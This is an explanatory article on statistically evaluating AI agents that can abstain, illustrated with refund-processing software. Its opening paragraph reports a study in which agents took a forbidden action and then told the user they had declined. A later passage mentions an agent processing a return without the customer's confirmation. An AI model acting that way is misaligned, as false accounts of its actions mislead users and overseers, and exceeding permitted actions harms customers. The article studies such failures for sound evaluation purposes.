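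An agent's final message doesn't prove that it abstained. In 115 runs, agents took the forbidden action and then told the user they had declined. Liu and colleagues caught 98 of these by also checking the log of actions. In about 18% of the runs on faulty tasks, the agent did no harm but stopped without explaining why. A clerk at the refund desk might not notice that such a case needed attention.

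Half the tasks in this test are faulty by design, so the results don't show how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary use. To measure that, the refund company needs a sample of ordinary cases.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as the software acts on more steps. To draw it, the tester takes steps for which she knows the right action and sorts the software's proposals by confidence. She then lowers the confidence threshold and plots selective risk against coverage at each setting. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010).

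Suppose the company compares two systems on the same 1,000 steps. System A proposes the right action on 95% of them and System B on 90%.

| Coverage | Wrong actions by A | Selective risk of A | Wrong actions by B | Selective risk of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5.0% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 90% | 34 | 3.8% | 27 | 3.0% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.5% | 2 | 0.25% |
| 50% | 12 | 2.4% | 1 | 0.2% |

If the software had to act on every step, the company should choose A. At 80% coverage, A acts on 20 of its 50 wrong proposals, a false-positive rate of 40%, while B acts on 2 of its 100, a rate of 2%. If errors are independent, A would take at least one wrong action in 33% of twenty-step refunds, and B in 4%. The company should therefore deploy B, despite its lower accuracy, if clerks can handle the other 20% of steps.

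False-positive rates can mislead when systems make different numbers of wrong proposals. A third system that made only 20 wrong proposals and acted on 2 of them would have a false-positive rate of 10%, five times B's, but would do no more harm. To choose between systems, the company should compare wrong actions at the same coverage.

Comparing systems at the same coverage is important because a system can make fewer errors just by doing less. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random lowers the number of wrong answers without improving any decision. A model trained to abstain typically has one fixed coverage level, so testing it gives a single point instead of a curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage, which is easy to compare across systems with adjustable thresholds.

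Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, but this can rank systems badly. Selective risk divides errors by the number of actions, which is very small at the left end of the curve. With 1,000 steps, an error on the most confident proposal adds about 33 times as much area as an error on the 800th. At 80% coverage, the software would act on both proposals, and each error would count as one wrong action. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) gives an example in which the area improves even though accuracy and ranking both get worse. The paper proposes dividing errors by the total number of cases instead, which gives the per-step error rate. For a long chain, the company can read that rate at the coverage it plans to use.

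### How many error-free trials a test needs

After n independent trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, as noted earlier. It is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no errors falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this kind of bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

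| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion |

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the figure for 0.1%, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the figure for one in a billion.

Kaur applies the same arithmetic to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that ask language models for harmful content. If a model complies with none of them, the 95% upper bound on its compliance rate is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts. The test is much better at distinguishing between higher failure rates than between lower ones. A perfect result multiplies the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by about 0.07. When the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, which hardly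 changes the odds.

A good system can also fail a test that allows no errors. If the refund software's true error rate is 0.005%, half the 0.01% limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 steps without an error. The company can allow for a few errors by planning a longer test. For a 5% limit with 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the required length as 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. For a 0.01% limit with 95% confidence, the company would need about 47,000 steps if it allowed one error and 63,000 if it allowed two. It has to choose the plan in advance, because extending the test after each error would give the software extra chances to pass, and the company could no longer claim 95% confidence.

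The number of trials that count also depends on which error rate is being measured. An earlier example required a false-positive rate of 0.02% to keep a 500-step chain within a 1% error budget. Only steps with a wrong proposal count towards that rate, and the company needs 15,000 such steps. If the software proposes a wrong action on 10% of steps, the company must test about 150,000 steps in total.

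### Steps from the same chain

Steps from one refund are not independent trials, because errors tend to cluster in the same refunds. A standard correction is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives for groups of equal size as

$$1+\rho(B-1)$$

where B is the number of steps in each chain and ρ is the correlation between steps in the same chain. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) divides the number of observations by this figure to get the effective number. If ρ is 0.1 and each refund has twenty steps, the design effect is 2.9. Thirty thousand steps then provide about as much information as 10,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.01% to roughly 0.03%.

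One reading test for language models has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

Testing the same refund repeatedly has limited benefit. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that correlated judgments eventually become nearly redundant. When the correlation ρ is 0.1, even unlimited observations from one group are worth at most ten independent ones. The company should spend its testing budget on new refunds wherever it can.

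A simpler solution is to count each complete refund as one trial. If 299 refunds contain no wrong action, the company can be 95% confident that the whole-chain error rate is below 1%, even if the steps within a refund are not independent. This takes 5,980 steps, about the same number it would need to show a per-step rate of 0.05% with independent steps. The refunds still have to be independent of each other. A week of refunds from one faulty batch of kettles provides less information than the same number spread over a year.

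### Finding rarer errors

Testers can concentrate on hard cases if they know where errors are likely. Suppose 1% of refunds involve a customer with two identical orders, and other evidence shows that the software handles the remaining 99% safely. If the company tests 3,000 of these two-order refunds and finds no errors, the error rate on them is below 0.1%, so errors on them affect less than 0.001% of all refunds. With a random sample, the company would need to test 300,000 refunds to show the same thing.

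The saving depends on the evidence about the other 99%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes a stronger version for computer programs, which uses mathematical proof to rule out errors for most inputs and tests a sample of the rest. Such proofs could cover a rule that blocks refunds above the purchase price, but not a judgement about a customer's complaint.

Hard cases should also be ones that good and bad systems would handle differently. In an example by Kaur, 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones fail a test, so passing it once reduces the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If 90% of both kinds failed, the result would provide no evidence of whether a model is safe.

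Reweighted sampling, or importance sampling, uses hard cases to estimate the ordinary error rate. The tester draws unusual cases more often than they occur and gives each one less weight. If a case has probability P in ordinary use and Q in the test, its weight is P/Q:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{error}_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Suppose one kind of double order makes up 1 in 10,000 refunds, but the tester makes it 1 in 10 of her sample. Each double order in the sample then has a weight of 0.001. If she tests 1,000 refunds and finds 20 errors, all in double orders, her estimate of the overall error rate is 0.002%. With ordinary sampling, she would see one error in every 50,000 refunds on average.

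The estimate can be badly wrong if the test rarely includes another kind of dangerous case, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. If that case makes up 1 in 1,000 ordinary refunds but only 1 in 100,000 test refunds, the tester will probably miss it. If it does appear and the software fails, that single error has a weight of 100 and raises her estimate to about 10%.

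Long chains make this harder because the weights from each step are multiplied together. If the tester doubles the probability of a particular outcome at each of twenty steps, a run with all those outcomes has a weight of about one in a million. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) notes that earlier methods don't scale to long chains with many possible states. Its method adjusts the sampling to the system's current state. On four simulated systems, it gave more accurate estimates than the methods it was compared with.

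*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared four ways to estimate the chance of a rare single-token output, and the two based on importance sampling did best. Liu, Didier and colleagues describe a newer method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). It samples only from the original model and periodically shifts more of the testing effort to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. So the tester doesn't have to design a separate set of hard cases, but she needs an early sign that an answer is going wrong.

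### Extrapolating from the tail

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely a model is to fail in ways too rare to appear in a test. They measure the probability that the model fails on each query, rather than recording only whether it fails. They use the ten queries with the highest probabilities to predict the failure probability of the worst query in a much larger set.

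Let p be the failure probability that only 1 in n queries exceeds. They convert it to a score ψ, and for large n the relationship is roughly a straight line:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),\qquad \log\frac{1}{n}=a\psi+b$$

The ten highest scores determine a and b. Suppose 1 in 100 refunds has an error probability above 0.01%, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. A straight line then predicts that 1 in 10,000 will be above 0.6%, and 1 in a million above 5%.

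Forecasts of the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, based on a test of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful as an early warning, but a tenfold error could decide whether the refund company meets its error budget.

The method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries and that the test is large enough to show the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, and their larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the tests. An error with a separate cause may not lie on the line. For example, if the software always fails when an order spans a change in the return window, testing ordinary refunds may not reveal it.

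Deliberately searching for failures relies on different assumptions. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss important ones by looking in the wrong place. The company could use both methods, since each may find problems the other misses.

### Running the system on contexts it creates

All these estimates can be too low if the tester uses only files that clerks produced. The software then never has to continue from its own mistakes, so the test can't show a cascade. Self-driving car researchers call this open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, the system controls the car and has to handle the results of its own actions.

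Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared models' errors on recorded data with how well they steered a simulated car. Models with the same average error could differ greatly in how well they drove. Small errors in random directions may only make the car wobble, while a steady error in one direction leads to a crash. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports that, across the 45 models in the 2018 study, squared error on recorded data had a correlation of only 0.39 with driving success. Better error measures raised the correlation above 0.6.

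The problem remains with much newer models. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six driving models on 269 turns. On recorded data, the four with scores planned 86–95% of turns successfully. When the models drove the car, the six passed only 36% on average, even under a more lenient rule. The two kinds of test used different scenes, but the gap also appeared within a single set of turns. One model's plans strayed too far from the human path on 2–3% of frames when the car was where the human driver had been, and on 12% when the model drove.

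They also changed the car's position or direction at the entrance to a junction. Turning the car by 4° towards the side on which a model was vulnerable made the model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect. Someone testing refund software could similarly change one entry in a file, such as whether an item is faulty, and see whether the software detects the mistake or bases later decisions on it.

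Tests on recorded data are still useful for early comparisons. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between a newer recorded-data score and closed-loop driving performance. But the comparison covered only eight methods, and some pairs ranked in the opposite order in closed-loop driving.

Recorded tests can also be too harsh because they may count a valid alternative as an error. In an example from *GUI-Libra* (2026), an agent that operates computer screens chooses the recorded action 20% of the time and another valid action 70% of the time, so it succeeds 90% of the time. After further training, it chooses the recorded action 40% of the time and the other valid one 10% of the time. Its score on recorded data doubles, while its true success rate falls to 50%. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent whose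 success rate was 12% on recorded data and 36% when tested live. *UItron* (2025) reports a similar pattern and attributes it to the agent's freedom to explore and recover from errors.

The refund company could build a test copy of its system with simulated customers. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this for shop and airline customer service. A language model plays the customer, while the agent follows written rules and changes a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct result. This check allows the agent to take different routes to the same result, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a broken rule, such as when the agent processes a return without the customer's confirmation.

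The test should check each action as well as the result. It should also include real abstentions, where a clerk takes the step and the software then continues. If every test case ended at the first abstention, the company would never see how the software handles later steps.

### Measuring complete chains

Suppose the company runs 1,000 twenty-step refunds this way, and 30 contain a wrong action. The whole-chain error rate is 3%, with a 95% upper bound of about 4%. This figure doesn't show when the errors happen.

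A second measure is the number of steps until the first false positive. Suppose the first false positive comes at step 11 on average in the 30 bad refunds. The other 970 refunds have none in their twenty steps, so the tester knows only that their number is above twenty. Leaving them out would make the software look far worse than it is, so the tester should add their 19,400 steps to the 330 steps from the bad refunds. Dividing the total by the 30 first errors gives one first error per 660 steps or so.

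She should also calculate this rate for each kind of step, since the errors may be concentrated in one kind. If 18 of the 30 first errors occur at payment steps and nearly every refund has one payment, the error rate at that step is about 1.8%. This would justify a higher threshold for payments.

The third measure is the number of abstentions per chain, which shows how much work is left for clerks. The average can hide how abstentions are distributed. An average of four per refund could mean four in every refund, or twenty in a fifth of refunds and none in the rest. In the second case, a clerk could handle that fifth entirely and leave the rest to the system.

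The company can make a chain-level version of the risk-coverage curve by plotting the whole-chain error rate against abstentions per chain at several thresholds, using separate runs for each threshold.

### Repeating the same task

Average success also doesn't show whether an agent will handle the same request the same way tomorrow. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If it succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

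$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For an agent that succeeds in six of eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test several programs and keep one that works, but not a company that pays a refund on the first attempt.

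Two agents with the same average success rate of 90% can differ in how reliable they are. If an agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^8 (the chance that all eight attempts at a random task succeed) is 90%. If it has a 90% chance on every attempt at every task, its pass^8 is only 43%. The company can handle the first agent by finding the kinds of refund that the agent can't do and giving them to clerks. This doesn't work for the second agent, because any refund may go wrong.

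In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks, with a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 2%, so some tasks must have been much easier than others. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the average success rate to measure consistency, which gives about 0.4 here. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) similarly separates differences between tasks from differences between runs of the same task.

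Neither measure distinguishes wrong actions from abstentions, since wrong actions and abstentions may both count as failures. For a system that can abstain, the company should also report the share of tasks with no false positives in any of k runs.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups. The consistency measures compare repeated runs, and the robustness measures test the agent under small changes to the task or its tools. The predictability measures cover calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures. The safety measures cover how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the results are.

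One study ran each task five times and also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Across 15 models released over about two years, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. Recent models were better calibrated than older ones, but on a set of general research tasks, their confidence was no better at separating successes from failures.

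Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent's results are on a task as (2s − 1)², where s is its success rate on that task. The measure is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half the runs succeed. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, so anyone who uses this measure has to look at accuracy too. They also keep safety out of their overall score, because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic action.

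Each agent gave its confidence only after it had finished, so the results don't show how well it would judge an action before taking it.

### Predicting Slow Judgments

A test can also fail because its data can't distinguish a good system from a poor one. This happened in Predicting Slow Judgments, a project by Ought and researchers at Oxford. They wanted software that could predict what people would conclude after careful thought, stay calibrated in unfamiliar situations, and ask a person or act cautiously when it didn't know.

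For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected judgements on two tasks. In the Fermi task, people estimated whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability after 15 seconds and could revise it after another minute and again after three more. In the Politifact task, they judged whether political statements were true, with up to eight minutes in total to search the web.

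The project collected 18,577 Fermi judgements and 7,974 Politifact judgements. The software had to predict each person's final probability. The table gives the average squared difference between the software's prediction and the person's final probability, so lower is better.

| Prediction method | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best method tested | 0.098 | 0.123 |
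| Average human answer, given whether the statement is true | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The best method reduced the error by 29% on Fermi questions but only 10% on Politifact statements. It relied on other people's answers to the same question and did not use the question's text or the person's identity. It therefore couldn't predict answers to a question that nobody had answered.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their data had serious limitations. People's quick and slow judgements were too similar for the data to be as useful for studying careful thought as the researchers had hoped. Differences between people were also hard to separate from chance, partly because half of the participants answered five questions or fewer. When the researchers ranked people on half of their Fermi answers and checked the ranking on the other half, they couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were equally good.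 Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the software to learn which kinds of question were difficult.

They recommended tasks that reward longer work, more answers per person, practice questions and more detailed responses. A much larger set of questions would also help, and most of the extra data could be cheap, quick judgements.

The test also couldn't show whether the software stayed calibrated in unfamiliar situations, because the training and test cases were drawn at random from the same data, and the same people and questions could appear in both. A future version could hold back whole topics from training and plot a risk-coverage curve for them. If the software abstained on the questions it was most likely to get wrong, its error rate on the rest would fall sharply as it abstained more.

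### When the judges are wrong

Errors and disagreements among human judges limit the smallest error rate that a test can measure. Suppose two clerks independently check the same refund steps and disagree on 4% of them. If each clerk is wrong with probability e, they disagree when exactly one is wrong:

$$2e(1-e)=0.04$$

This gives an error rate of about 2% per clerk. If one clerk marks a test of 30,000 steps, perfect software would appear to make about 600 mistakes. Software with an actual error rate of 0.01% would appear to make only about three more, far too few to notice. Even if the company knew the clerk's error rate exactly, it would need nearly eight million steps to detect the difference reliably.

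Having several clerks judge each step helps only if their errors are independent, as with votes among a model's answers. If they are, the majority of three clerks would be wrong on about 0.12% of steps, and the majority of five on about 0.008%. Clerks may also disagree because the rules allow more than one action, in which case the company should list all the acceptable actions instead of taking a vote.

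Faulty answer keys cause the same problem in published tests. Three reviewers rated 94–98% of a sample of the pairs in *AgentAbstain* as well designed, so the remaining 2–6% could hide any smaller difference between agents. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline part of *τ-bench* after another team found errors in them. Without those tasks, agents appeared better calibrated, because a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

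Having a specialist review only the steps where the software and the first clerk disagree costs less than having five clerks check everything. In the test of 30,000 steps, she would review about 600 and could remove most of the false alarms. She would miss steps where the software and the clerk are both wrong, and these are likely because the software learned from clerks. She should therefore also check a random sample of the steps on which they agree. If she finds no errors in 3,000 of these, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of shared errors is below about 0.1%, provided that she makes no mistakes herself.
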